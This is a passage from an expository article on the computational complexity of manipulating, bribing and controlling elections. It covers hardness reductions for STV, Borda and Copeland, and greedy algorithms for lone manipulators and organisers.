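| "Yes" and "No" for each team | 22 each for team 1, 26 for team 2, 30 for team 3 | Mostly the team's reserve |
| A job donor and a quota donor for each team | 23 each for team 1, 27 for team 2, 31 for team 3 | Mostly each other |

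The proof uses the job candidates to check that every job has a team, and the quota candidate to check that the firm hires no more than two teams. All seven candidates start one vote behind Ada, so each can outlast her only with extra votes from the donors.

The last two rows of the table contain the machinery. Yes and No for team 1 have the same number of votes, so the manipulator's single ballot decides which of them STV eliminates first. If she ranks Yes first, the count begins as follows:

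1. No goes out with 22 votes. Two of them pass to Yes, who now has 25 including the manipulator's. One passes to the quota donor, who now has 24, and the other 19 go to the reserve.
2. The job donor is now last, with 23, and goes out. Jobs 1, 2 and 3 receive two votes each and rise to 36. The other 17 go to the quota donor, who rises to 41 and is out of danger.
3. Yes is now last, with 25, and goes out. The manipulator's ballot passes to her next choice.

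If she ranks No first, Yes is eliminated first and its one spare vote goes to the job donor instead. The quota donor then has the fewest votes and is eliminated, which gives two votes to the quota candidate and none to the jobs. That one spare vote decides which donor survives, and so which candidates gain votes. Her choice of Yes or No therefore represents hiring the team or turning it down.

Team 2's candidates start with at least 26 votes, so STV reaches them only after it has finished with team 1. By then the manipulator's ballot has passed to her second choice, which settles team 2 in the same way. Her third choice then settles team 3. One ballot can decide all three teams because each candidate it supports is eliminated soon after receiving its vote.

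After nine eliminations the count depends only on which teams she has hired. Suppose she ranks Cleo fourth and Ada survives any tie for last place. (If Ada didn't, the manipulator could rescue a single missed job by ranking it fourth.) Here are the results if she hires more than one team:

| Teams hired | Lowest job candidate | Quota candidate | Ada | Next out | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
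| 1 and 2 | 34 | 36 | 35 | Job 6 | Ada |
| 2 and 3 | 34 | 36 | 35 | Job 1 or 2 | Ada |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 36 | 34 | 35 | The quota candidate | Ada |
| 1 and 3 | 36 | 36 | 35 | Ada | Cleo |

Hiring one team or none leaves at least three job candidates with 34 votes, and Ada wins again. In the last row, Ada's 35 votes pass to Cleo, and so do each job candidate's votes when STV later eliminates that candidate. In the other rows, the job candidates' votes go to Ada first, and Cleo never catches up.

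The numbers work for any instance. Suppose there are n teams and 3k jobs, and the manipulator hires h teams. When STV has dealt with every team, the counts are:

- Ada has 12n − 1 votes.
- Each job candidate has 12n − 2, plus 2 for every hired team that does the job.
- The quota candidate has 12n + 2(k − h).

Ada is last exactly when every job has a team and h is at most k. Since k teams can do at most 3k jobs, no job is then done twice, and the hired teams are an exact cover. A ballot with 24 names can be filled in 24! ways (about 6 × 10²³), but the first three names determine the outcome, and the manipulator has eight real choices for them. Menton and Singh point out that her problem is NP-hard even if she has to decide only the first n places on her ballot.

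A special tie-breaking rule is convenient here but not necessary. Conitzer and Walsh report that STV is hard to manipulate under any tie-breaking method, because one can prove hardness using elections in which no ties occur.

Later papers reuse the construction for other questions. Dey and colleagues ask whether an observer who sees only the ballots can tell that a given voter might have lied. The observer has to look for an honest ranking that would have elected someone the voter likes less than the actual winner. This is easy for a single suspect under a scoring rule, but NP-complete under STV, because searching through possible honest ballots is as hard as searching through possible lies. *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (2023) adapts the same proof to show that under STV it can be hard to tell whether votes that haven't arrived could still elect a given candidate.

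### Why no place on the ballot is safe to fill

Under Borda, the points a candidate gets from a ballot depend only on her position. Under plain Copeland, a ballot affects a candidate's score only through which candidates are below her, regardless of their order. A lone manipulator can therefore use the fast greedy method in the 1989 paper, which puts the manipulator's favourite first and fills the remaining places from the top down, checking that each candidate can take the next place without beating the favourite. If a candidate is safe in second place, she stays safe however the candidates below her are ordered.

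This guarantee fails under second-order Copeland. Conitzer and Walsh explain that reordering only the candidates below a given candidate can change her score by changing how many contests they win, since her score depends on the wins of the candidates she beats. In the three-clause election, swapping z and not-z at the bottom of the ballot can make Cleo lose, even though neither z nor not-z can win.

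Under STV, even the first step of the greedy method, putting Cleo first, is a mistake. The manipulator's ballot then stays with Cleo while Yes and No tie for each team, so the tie-breaking rule determines which teams are hired. To break those ties herself, she has to rank three hopeless candidates above Cleo. She also can't choose those three one at a time, because hiring team 2 raises three job candidates above Ada, just as hiring team 1 does, and she can't tell that it is a mistake until she makes the later choices. Menton and Singh note a related oddity of STV, which is that ranking a candidate higher can sometimes make that candidate do worse.

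Comparing closely related rules suggests that these knock-on effects make manipulation hard. Copeland is easy to manipulate, but adding the second-order tie-break makes manipulation NP-hard. The same happens when Borda is replaced by Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recounts. On each ballot, a removal takes a point from every candidate ranked above the removed one, so the order of the weak candidates affects the scores of the strong ones. Conitzer and Walsh report that manipulation is also NP-hard under Nanson's rule, which removes everyone below the average Borda score in each round. They observe that rules with several rounds of elimination tend to be harder to manipulate than rules with one.

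Conitzer and Walsh describe a preliminary round in which candidates meet in pairs and only the one whom more voters prefer goes through to the main election. Adding this single round often makes an easily manipulated rule hard to manipulate. If n of the pairs are tied, one ballot can pick any of 2^n sets of candidates to go through, which closely resembles the second-order Copeland proof.

*Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012) follows the STV pattern for another elimination rule that counts vetoes. The manipulator again decides which candidate in each pair is eliminated, and her choices select sets for a cover. Her favourite survives a later phase of the count only if the selected sets cover every element and are few enough.

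Both proofs fit the explanation by Guo and colleagues well, since in each the manipulator is looking for a set of candidates to promote. Their remedy would also work here. If the manipulator knew which literal to raise in each pair, or which teams to hire, she could write out her ballot at once and check it by counting the votes. She can't learn this from the honest votes, because they leave x level with not-x and give Yes and No the same number of first places, so neither candidate in the pair is stronger.

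However, both proofs start from problems that already involve choosing a set, which weakens the support they provide. A reduction from Exact Cover has to represent the choice of a cover somewhere in the election, and here the ballot represents it. The proofs show that a search over sets of candidates is enough to make manipulation hard, but not that hardness always comes from such a search.

Both proofs also require that the number of candidates can grow without limit, since every extra variable or team adds several. With a fixed number m, there are only m! possible ballots, so a manipulator facing four candidates can try all 24 ballots. Under STV, she doesn't need to try every ballot. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) cites an algorithm whose running time grows as 1.62^m, which is about 100,000 for 24 candidates.

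## Hardness proofs with no set of candidates to choose

A lone manipulator facing three candidates can try all six possible ballots. A coalition of equally weighted voters can also check every option, because the result depends only on how many of them cast each ballot. A hundred manipulators have about 97 million combinations to check, which a computer can do easily. But if their ballots carry different weights, it matters who casts which one, and the number of combinations rises to 6¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10⁷⁸.

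In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007) proved that under many rules this makes the coalition's problem NP-complete, even with three or four candidates. With three candidates there are only two rivals, and only four possible sets of rivals, so the difficulty can't come from a search over sets of candidates.

### Dividing the weights

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are standing in a weighted veto election. An honest voter of weight 4 has vetoed Cleo. Four manipulators with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 want her to win or tie, so Ada and Ben must each receive vetoes worth at least 4. The manipulators' weights total 8, so they must split into two groups of equal weight, which they can do as 3 + 1 and 2 + 2. A coalition with weights 3, 3 and 2 also totals 8 but can't split equally, so one rival always gets vetoes worth 3 or less and beats Cleo.

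We can turn any list of whole numbers into such an election. If the numbers add up to 2K, each becomes the weight of one manipulator, and Cleo starts with honest vetoes with total weight K. The coalition can make her win exactly when the list splits into two parts that each add up to K, which is the Partition problem. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm (2003), in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, don't count a tie as a win, so their proof doubles every weight and gives Cleo 2K − 1 honest vetoes. In the example, the weights become 6, 4, 4 and 2, Cleo has seven vetoes, and each rival needs eight.

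Telling the manipulators whom to target would not help, because they already know that both rivals have to lose ground.

The number of candidates needed for this kind of hardness depends on the rule:

| Candidates needed | Rules |
|---|---|
| 3 | Borda, veto, STV, plurality with runoff |
| 4 | Copeland, maximin |
| 7 | Randomised cup |
| Never hard | Plurality, ordinary cup |

Plurality with runoff holds a second round between the top two candidates. Maximin scores each candidate by the votes she gets in her worst head-to-head contest. A cup is a knockout tournament of head-to-head contests, and a randomised cup draws the schedule only after everyone has voted.

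The table largely reflects whether the manipulators can all cast the same ballot. Under plurality, they all vote for Cleo. Every other scoring rule is hard with three candidates because second place also earns points. A manipulator who ranks Cleo first still has to give points to Ada or Ben, and the coalition has to divide those points so that neither rival gets too many.

With three candidates, manipulating Copeland is easy. Conitzer and colleagues show that if any combination of ballots makes Cleo win, she can also win with all the manipulators voting identically, so the manipulators need to test only six ballots. A fourth candidate can make identical ballots useless. Suppose that, whatever the coalition does, Cleo beats Ada and Ben, each of them beats Dan, and Dan beats Cleo. The honest voters leave Ada and Ben tied. If either beats the other, the winner ties Cleo on two wins, which counts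 as a failure here. Cleo therefore wins only if Ada and Ben stay tied, which requires exactly half the coalition's weight to rank Ada above Ben.

STV with three candidates forces a split for a different reason. Suppose Ben has 23 first places, Ada has 16 and Cleo has 16, and the manipulators again have weights 6, 4, 4 and 2. Ben's votes would pass to Cleo, but Ada's would pass to Ben. Cleo therefore needs Ben to be eliminated first, so she and Ada must each reach 24. The manipulators have to give half their weight to Ada, Cleo's rival, to keep her from being eliminated before Ben.

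Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s Voting Rules*, found the same dividing line in two elimination rules. Baldwin's rule is hard for a weighted coalition to manipulate with three candidates, and in their proof some manipulators have to rank Cleo first while others put a rival above her. Nanson's rule is easy with three candidates, because identical ballots are enough, and becomes hard with four. Borda is already hard with three, so adding elimination rounds can make a weighted coalition's task easier. For a lone manipulator with many candidates, however, moving from Borda to Nanson makes the task harder.

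Destructive attacks fit the pattern too. To stop Ada from winning under Borda, veto, Copeland or maximin, the coalition picks a rival who might beat her, and every member ranks that rival first and Ada last. They need to try this only once for each rival. Under STV with three candidates, however, stopping Ada can require lifting both rivals above her in the first round, so the coalition again has to divide its weight between them. Conitzer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete.

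These results also extend to a lone manipulator who is unsure how others will vote. The proof replaces each member of the weighted coalition with a voter who is equally likely to cast any of the six ballots. Cleo then has some chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have made her win. Even deciding whether her chance is above zero is therefore NP-hard, with three candidates and no coordination among the voters.

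This hardness may not protect a real election, because Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous. In the veto election, the coalition can go through its members one by one and record every total that some subset of them could reach. With 100 shareholders and a billion votes between them, this takes at most about 10¹¹ simple steps, whereas there are about 10³⁰ ways to divide the shareholders into two groups. The weighted results show that manipulation can be hard without many sets of candidates to choose from, but they leave open whether it can be hard with neither those sets nor very large weights.

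### Two ballots under Borda

Manipulating an unweighted Borda election is NP-hard for two manipulators, even though they have no set of candidates to choose. A lone manipulator can quickly work out how to vote, but the complexity for coalitions was long unknown, and Faliszewski and Procaccia still called it an "enigmatic open problem" in 2010. Davies and colleagues proved hardness in 2011, as did Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. Both teams reduced from the same number puzzle.

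The puzzle is *Permutation Sum*. Given n whole numbers, can we write the numbers from 1 to n in two orders so that adding the two orders position by position gives the n numbers? For 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9 (adapted from an example in *Finite Pinwheel Covering*, 2026), the orders 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 work. Each order adds up to n(n + 1)/2, so the given numbers must add up to n(n + 1).

Getting the total right isn't enough. Take these two lists of six numbers, which both add up to 42:

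- 5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 10
- 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9

The first has a solution:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Second order | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The second has none. The 6 in the first order is too big to be part of a 5, so it belongs to a 9 and needs a 3 beside it. The 2 can't belong to a 9, because it would need a 7, so it belongs to a 5 and also needs a 3. But the second order contains only one 3.

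Davies and colleagues turn such a list into a Borda election. The election for the second list has nine candidates. The two manipulators want Cleo to win, and the other candidates are Ada, Dan, and one rival for each of the six numbers. A tie again counts as a win for Cleo. First place is worth 8 points and last place 0, so the manipulators can raise Cleo's score from 560 to 576 by both ranking her first. The last column shows how many points each of the other candidates can gain without overtaking her.

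| Candidate | Points from the honest voters | Most they can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 560 | |
| Ada | 576 | 0 |
| Ben, Eve and Finn | 571 each | 5 each |
| Gus, Hana and Iris | 567 each | 9 each |
| Dan | 490 | 86 |

The scores force most of the two ballots:

1. Ada is 16 points ahead of Cleo, and two ballots can give Cleo at most 16. Both manipulators therefore have to rank Cleo first and Ada last.
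2. The seven places in between are worth 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which makes 56 over the two ballots. Dan can absorb at most 14 of these by coming second twice, so at least 42 go to the six rivals.
3. The six limits add up to exactly 42. Dan must therefore come second on both ballots, and every rival must land exactly on her or his limit.
4. Each ballot now has the points from 1 to 6 left to give out. The manipulators need two orders of these six numbers whose sums are 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 9.

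There are no such orders, so Cleo can't win. If Gus had one more point from the honest voters and Iris had one fewer, Gus's limit would be 8 and Iris's would be 10. The manipulators could then use the solution to the first list. One would vote Cleo, Dan, Gus, Iris, Finn, Hana, Eve, Ben, Ada. The other would vote Cleo, Dan, Hana, Iris, Ben, Eve, Gus, Finn, Ada.

The reduction also has to supply honest votes that produce these scores, which it does with pairs of voters. To raise Ben, one voter ranks him first, Dan second and the other seven in some fixed order. The second voter ranks those seven in reverse order, followed by Ben and then Dan. Together the two voters give Ben 9 points, Dan 7 and everyone else 8, so Ben gains two points on Dan and one on everyone else. Ben, Eve and Finn need 11 such pairs each, Gus, Hana and Iris need 7 each, and Ada needs 16, for a total of 140 honest voters.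 For a list of n numbers, the same method takes 2(n + 1)(n + 4) voters and n + 3 candidates, so the translation is fast.

Betzler and colleagues' construction uses only three honest voters, but it needs many dummy candidates to produce the required scores. It turns the list 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 into an election with 301 candidates, of whom 288 are dummies. The problem is NP-complete even with only five ballots, including those of the two manipulators.

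Here the honest scores determine exactly how far each rival has to be held down, so the targets are already fixed, but the manipulators still have to solve Permutation Sum. Each ballot does put some rivals in its upper half and others in its lower half. If that counted as choosing sets of candidates, however, so would every ranking. The general claim would then no longer distinguish hard problems from easy ones, and it would be false that fixing the targets removes the hardness.

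The difficulty depends on tight limits. The last j places on two ballots are worth j(j − 1) points, so Cleo can win only if, for every j, the j lowest limits add up to at least that much. Betzler and colleagues prove that if the sum is at least 1.5j(j − 1) for every j, two manipulators can always succeed, and a simple greedy method finds their ballots. The hard elections meet the first condition but not the second. In the example, the four lowest limits belong to Ada, Ben, Eve and Finn and add up to 15. A total below 12 would have ruled Cleo out, and a total of 18 would have met the second condition for j = 4. Betzler and colleagues think such tight limits are unlikely in realistic elections with many candidates, and they say their result has little bearing on whether people can manipulate Borda in practice.

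### A scheduling problem behind the puzzle

The proof that Permutation Sum is NP-hard comes from work on machine scheduling. In *Minimizing makespan in a two-machine flow shop with delays and unit-time operations*, Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra (2004) studied jobs that each spend one unit of time on a first machine, wait, and then spend one unit on a second. The waiting times differ from job to job, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The unequal waits make this problem NP-hard, even though every operation takes the same time. Without waits, a method due to Johnson finds the best schedule quickly, even when the jobs take different amounts of time on the machines.

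A bakery shows the connection. A baker has 12 hours to make six loaves, each of which needs an hour in the mixer and later an hour in the oven. Each machine takes one loaf at a time. Between mixing and baking, three of the loaves have to rise for at least seven hours and the other three for at least three hours. She may as well use the mixer for the first six hours and the oven for the last six. Number the mixer hours forwards from 1 to 6, and the oven hours backwards from the end, also from 1 to 6. A loaf can rise for seven hours only if its two numbers add up to at most 5, and for three hours only if they add up to at most 9. The six limits add up to 42, and so do the mixer and oven numbers, so every loaf would have to meet its limit exactly. No schedule does this, so the baker can't finish in time. She could finish if one of the three-hour loaves needed four hours instead and another needed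 only two.

Betzler and colleagues trace the reductions back one step further, to *3-Partition*, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal totals. This problem translates into the scheduling problem, which translates into Permutation Sum, which translates into Borda. The resulting elections are large. Six numbers between 10 and 20, to be divided into two triples that each add up to 40, become an election with 240 rivals, before any dummies are added.

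The reduction from 3-Partition shows that Permutation Sum is *strongly* NP-complete, which means that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. Its numbers are always small, because no sum of two numbers from 1 to n exceeds 2n. Partition with small numbers can be solved quickly by recording every total the coalition can reach, but that method doesn't work here. The manipulators would also have to track which scores they had already used on each ballot, and the number of possible records grows exponentially with n. The problem is therefore hard for two voters with one ordinary vote each, even without large weights or a choice of targets.

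The same puzzle appears in other fields. Davies and colleagues connect it to reconstructing a grid of zeros and ones from X-rays taken along its rows, columns and diagonals. For the list 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, the task is to place six rooks on a six-by-six board so that none attacks another, three on squares whose row and column numbers add up to 5 and three on squares where they add up to 9. *Near-Tight Approximation Algorithms for Bottleneck Multiple Knapsack Problems* (2026) uses the puzzle to prove that a packing problem is hard.

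Some cases close to the puzzle were still open when the two teams wrote. Nordh conjectured that two manipulators can work out their Borda ballots quickly if no two rivals have the same limit. Betzler and colleagues had no hardness proof for coalitions of any fixed size above two. Yu had told colleagues in 1996 that he could extend the scheduling proof to cover these coalitions, but he died in 2002 and nobody had reconstructed his argument.

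### Choosing voters instead

Other attacks involve a search over sets of voters, as when an organiser adds or deletes voters under approval voting, which Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved NP-complete. Bribery involves this search by definition. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) define the problem as deciding whether the briber can afford some set of voters whose new ballots would make the beneficiary win. They proved that this is NP-complete under approval voting, although manipulation by a coalition is easy there because its members approve Cleo and nobody else. Under plurality, bribery is easy if voters have only weights, but NP-complete if they have both weights and prices. An example with two candidates shows why prices matter. Ada is Cleo's only rival, so the briber has no choice of which candidate to target. Suppose all the votes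 belong to four supporters of Ada with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and each charges a price equal to their weight. A briber with a budget of 4 wants Cleo to tie for first place. He has to buy votes with a total weight of at least 4 for a total price of at most 4, so he needs a set of voters with exactly half the weight. Finding such a set is the Partition problem again.

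## Algorithms that replace the search by a forced choice

Planning an attack is easy when the attacker can settle each part of it without knowing how the other parts will turn out. Under Borda, a lone manipulator can fill in her ballot from the top down without ever having to go back and change a place, but two manipulators may have to solve Permutation Sum.

### Filling in a ballot from the top

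In the greedy method of Bartholdi and colleagues, the manipulator ranks the beneficiary first. She then fills each following place with any remaining candidate who can take it without stopping the beneficiary from winning. If no remaining candidate can, the beneficiary can't win.

Suppose five people vote under Borda, where first place among five candidates earns 4 points and last place earns none:

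- One voter ranks them Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve.
- One voter ranks them Ben, Cleo, Dan, Ada, Eve.
- One voter ranks them Cleo, Dan, Ada, Ben, Eve.
- Two voters rank them Dan, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Eve.

Dan has 14 points, Ada 13, Ben 12, Cleo 11 and Eve none. A sixth voter wants Cleo to win outright, so she ranks Cleo first, which raises Cleo's total to 15. The table shows the total each other candidate would reach in each of the remaining places.

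| Place | Points | Ben | Ada | Dan | Eve | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 3 | Eve |
| Third | 2 | 14 | 15 | 16 | | Ben |
| Fourth | 1 | | 14 | 15 | | Ada |
| Fifth | 0 | | | 14 | | Dan |

Cleo wins with 15 points, and Ben, Ada and Dan have 14 each. Of the 120 possible ballots, only this one makes her win outright, and the manipulator finds it in at most ten checks. With twenty candidates, the manipulator would need at most 190 checks, although there are more than 10¹⁸ possible ballots.

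Sometimes several candidates fit a place. In the nine-voter election from the first section, a tenth voter working for Cleo could put either Ada or Dan second. With either choice, the voter gets stuck when filling last place, because Ben already has 20 points and Cleo has only 18.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the method always gives the right answer if the voting rule meets two conditions. The rule must be *responsive*, meaning that it gives each candidate a score and elects the one with the highest. It must also be *monotone*, meaning that if everyone below Ben on one ballot is also below him on another, the second ballot gives him at least as high a score as the first. Two ballots that put the same people below Ben, in any order, therefore give him the same score.

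To see why this is enough, suppose the manipulator gets stuck, but some other ballot would have made Cleo win. Let Gus be the unplaced candidate whom that winning ballot ranks highest. If the manipulator gives Gus the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates are below him. They are all below him on the winning ballot too, so his score is no higher than it is with that ballot. Cleo is first on the manipulator's ballot, so her score is no lower than with the winning ballot. She finishes ahead of Gus with the winning ballot, so she also finishes ahead of him with the manipulator's. The manipulator could therefore have given Gus the place, which contradicts the assumption that she was stuck.

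Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland all meet both conditions. So does any weighted mixture of their scores, and Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of one third of the Borda score plus one fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score. A lone manipulator's problem also stays easy when one of these scores is used to break ties in another, as in Copeland with ties broken by Borda.

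Second-order Copeland is not monotone, because reordering the candidates ranked below a candidate can change that candidate's tie-break score. Even ranking the beneficiary first can backfire. If doing so turns a tie into a win for the beneficiary, every rival who has beaten the beneficiary also gains a tie-break point.

The theorem shows that Borda is easy for one manipulator, but it doesn't extend to two. With two manipulators, whether Ben can safely take fourth place on one ballot depends on where he ranks on the other. Even a safe division of his points between the ballots may leave places that can't be safely assigned to the other candidates.

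### Deleting the rivals who have to go

An organiser who deletes candidates gets a similar guarantee under approval and Condorcet voting, but not under plurality. The table shows the difference in the nine-voter election, listing every set of rivals the organiser could delete to help Cleo and whether she then wins outright. For approval, each voter again approves their first two choices.

| Deleted | Approval | Condorcet | Plurality |
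|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | No |
| Ada | No | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Dan | No | No | No |
| Ada and Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ada and Dan | No | No | No |
| Ben and Dan | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cleo has three approvals, Ada has four and Ben has nine. Under approval voting, Cleo loses if Ada or Ben stays in the election, whoever else is deleted. Every successful deletion therefore includes both of them, and deleting both is enough. Hemaspaandra and colleagues' algorithm for approval voting deletes every rival with at least as many approvals as the beneficiary. Under Condorcet voting, the organiser deletes every rival who beats or ties the beneficiary head to head, which here means only Ben. Under either rule, she can judge each rival separately and then only has to check that she is allowed enough deletions. The resulting set is a canonical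 target set in a strong sense, because every other successful set contains it.

Under plurality, the same votes give two smallest successful sets of candidates to remove, Ada with Ben and Ben with Dan. Although Dan has no first places, the organiser has to remove him if Ada stays but not if Ada is removed, so the organiser can't decide whether to remove Dan without also deciding about Ada.

Approval is easy here only because voters don't approve anyone new when a candidate is deleted. Suppose each of the nine voters had to mark exactly two names. Ben is on every ballot, so deleting him would free nine marks. Six would pass to Cleo and three to Dan. Cleo would then beat Dan 9–5 with Ada on 4, so the organiser would no longer need to delete Ada. Under *Bloc voting*, each voter similarly marks a fixed number of names, equal to the number of seats. *A Broader Picture of the Complexity of Strategic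 Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2008) shows that controlling Bloc voting by adding or deleting candidates is NP-complete, because with one seat it is plurality.

Fixed totals also make some attacks impossible. A candidate who wins outright under approval or Condorcet voting still wins outright in any smaller field that includes her, so deleting her rivals can't stop her from winning, and adding candidates can't turn a loser into an outright winner. To stop her from winning outright by adding candidates, the organiser needs just one newcomer who beats or ties her, and can check the newcomers one at a time.

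The organiser's choice is also forced when some candidates must go through a preliminary round and a tie for first place eliminates everyone in the tie. Suppose Cleo is not already winning under approval voting. If two or more of her rivals share the highest total, the organiser puts all her rivals into the preliminary round. The tied leaders are eliminated, nobody advances, and Cleo wins the final unopposed. If only one rival has the highest total, no arrangement makes Cleo win.

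### Stopping a candidate

As Conitzer and colleagues showed for Borda, veto, Copeland and maximin, a coalition that wants to stop Ada can test her rivals one at a time, with every manipulator ranking that rival first and Ada last. This works because of the two conditions from the greedy theorem. Suppose some combination of ballots puts Ben ahead of Ada. If every manipulator moves Ben to the top and Ada to the bottom, his score can't fall and hers can't rise, so he is still ahead. The change might lift a third candidate above both of them, but Ada still loses. The argument holds for any number of manipulators, whatever their votes weigh, and for every positional scoring rule. With twenty candidates, the coalition has to count 19 elections.

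If a voting rule always elects somebody, preventing a candidate from being the only winner is never much harder than making a chosen candidate win or tie. Hemaspaandra and colleagues explain that a fast method for the second task can also be used for the first. We can run it once for each of Ada's rivals, and this will keep Ada from being the only winner whenever that is possible.

Some destructive attacks need two rivals. Suppose Ada is the Condorcet winner, and the organiser divides the voters into two groups. Each group sends its own Condorcet winner, if it has one, to a final. Ada misses the final if Ben beats or ties her in one group and Cleo does so in the other. Whether the organiser can arrange this depends on four numbers:

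- W voters rank Ada above both Ben and Cleo.
- L voters rank her below both.
- B voters rank Ben above her and Cleo below her.
- C voters rank Cleo above her and Ben below her.

The organiser puts the B voters into Ben's group and the C voters into Cleo's. Each W voter adds one to Ada's lead in whichever group they join, and each L voter subtracts one. Ada's leads over Ben in his group and Cleo in hers then add up to W − L − B − C, the lowest total the organiser can achieve. The plan works exactly when this total is zero or less, because the organiser can then spread the W voters so that neither rival falls behind. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with seven voters, where W = 3, L = 2, B = 1 and C = 1. The Condorcet winner beats each rival 4–3 overall, but a suitable division keeps her out of the final.

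With twenty candidates there are still only 171 pairs of rivals to test. The constructive version, in which the organiser divides the voters to make a given candidate win, is NP-complete.

### Knowing that an attack exists without finding it

Each of these algorithms finds an attack if there is one, although the formal problems require only deciding whether one exists. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* that a campaign manager wants the attack itself.

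Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) proved in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* that, under every voting rule, a fast way to decide whether an election can be attacked by adding or deleting candidates or voters also gives a fast way to find such an attack. Suppose an organiser knows that deleting five candidates is enough for her attack to succeed. She removes one candidate and asks whether four more deletions would be enough. If so, she leaves him out, and if not, she puts him back. She repeats this for each of the other candidates, reducing the number of deletions left whenever one stays out, and ends with a set that works.

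A manipulator can't always do this, because a half-finished ballot isn't an election, so she can't ask the same question about it. Hemaspaandra and colleagues constructed a voting rule that exploits this limitation. The candidates' names encode a logical formula, and the lower half of each ballot assigns true or false to the formula's variables. A voter's first choice wins only if her ballot makes the formula true.

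The formula must also come from a collection based on work by Allan Borodin and Alan Demers in 1976. A computer can quickly confirm that a formula belongs to the collection, and every formula in it has a solution, but no fast method finds a solution for all of them. A lone manipulator can therefore be certain that some ballot would make Cleo win, yet have no practical way to find it. Similarly, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, so we know that a 600-digit number has prime factors, but finding them may be impractical.

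Such a collection exists if P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have evidence that a computer can check quickly. The two classes differ if there is no fast way to factor large numbers.

Nobody would run a real election this way, and nearly all proofs that it is easy to decide whether an attack exists work by constructing the attack. The gap also doesn't weaken the hardness results, because a method that finds an attack whenever one exists can also be used to decide whether one exists.

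Two kinds of attack can succeed in exactly the same elections but require different actions. To stop Ada from winning, an organiser might send some candidates through a preliminary round while the others go straight to the final, or she might split all the candidates between two preliminary rounds. If everyone who ties for first place advances, each plan can succeed exactly when there is some group of candidates, including Ada, in which Ada doesn't win. The organiser puts that group into a preliminary round. Carleton and colleagues showed that, for this pair of attacks and the other known pairs of this kind, an organiser who has a successful action of one type can quickly turn it into one of the other, as long as counting the votes is quick.

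### When committee members have different values

With several seats to fill, an attacker may care about more than one candidate. Meir and colleagues consider a lone manipulator who likes some candidates equally and wants at least t of them elected. Under any scoring rule, she can choose as her intended winners the t favourites with the highest honest scores, plus the strongest remaining candidates for the other seats. She ranks these winners first, from weakest to strongest, because the weakest needs the most points. She then ranks everyone else, also from weakest to strongest. If this ballot fails, no ballot can get t of her favourites elected.

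The choice is no longer forced when the manipulator values some favourites more than others. Under *cumulative voting*, each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates. Suppose a manipulator has 10 points, Gus needs 6 of them to win a seat, and Eve and Finn need 5 each. If she values all three equally, she should elect Eve and Finn. If Gus is worth 9 to her and the others 4 each, she should elect Gus, but if the others are worth 5 each, she should elect them instead. This is the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Meir and colleagues report that manipulating cumulative voting is NP-complete when values can differ. But like Partition, the knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers are very large.

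Under approval voting, the organiser's choice stays simple even when candidates have unequal values. Suppose she adds three candidates and all of them win seats. Whichever three she adds, the three weakest previous winners lose their seats, because adding candidates doesn't change anyone's approval total. She therefore picks the three most valuable newcomers with enough approvals to displace those winners, and repeats the calculation for every other number of additions.

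It is also harder to stop a candidate when voters elect a committee. If there is only one seat, an organiser who adds voters under approval voting can easily keep Ada from winning it, because only one rival has to catch her. To keep her off a committee of ten, the organiser needs ten rivals to finish ahead of her, and Meir and colleagues report that this problem is NP-hard.

The members of a coalition may also disagree about who should win. *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2018) describes a jury of seven choosing two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony. Each member approves two pieces. The three junior members approve a piece from a video game and one from a film. Two of the four senior members approve two Beethoven pieces, and the other two approve two Mozart pieces. The game and film pieces win with three approvals each,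 while the others get two each.

If the four senior members vote together, they can elect any two of the classical pieces, but they first have to decide which two they want. In an election with one winner, they could test each candidate in turn, but the number of possible committees can grow exponentially with the number of seats.

Suppose both Beethoven enthusiasts value his concerto at 10 and his symphony at 9, both Mozart enthusiasts value the two Mozart pieces at 6 and 5, and nobody values the other composer's work. If the coalition wants the highest total value, it can add up each piece's value to its members. The concerto is worth 20, the symphony 18, and the Mozart pieces 12 and 10, so the coalition elects both Beethoven pieces.

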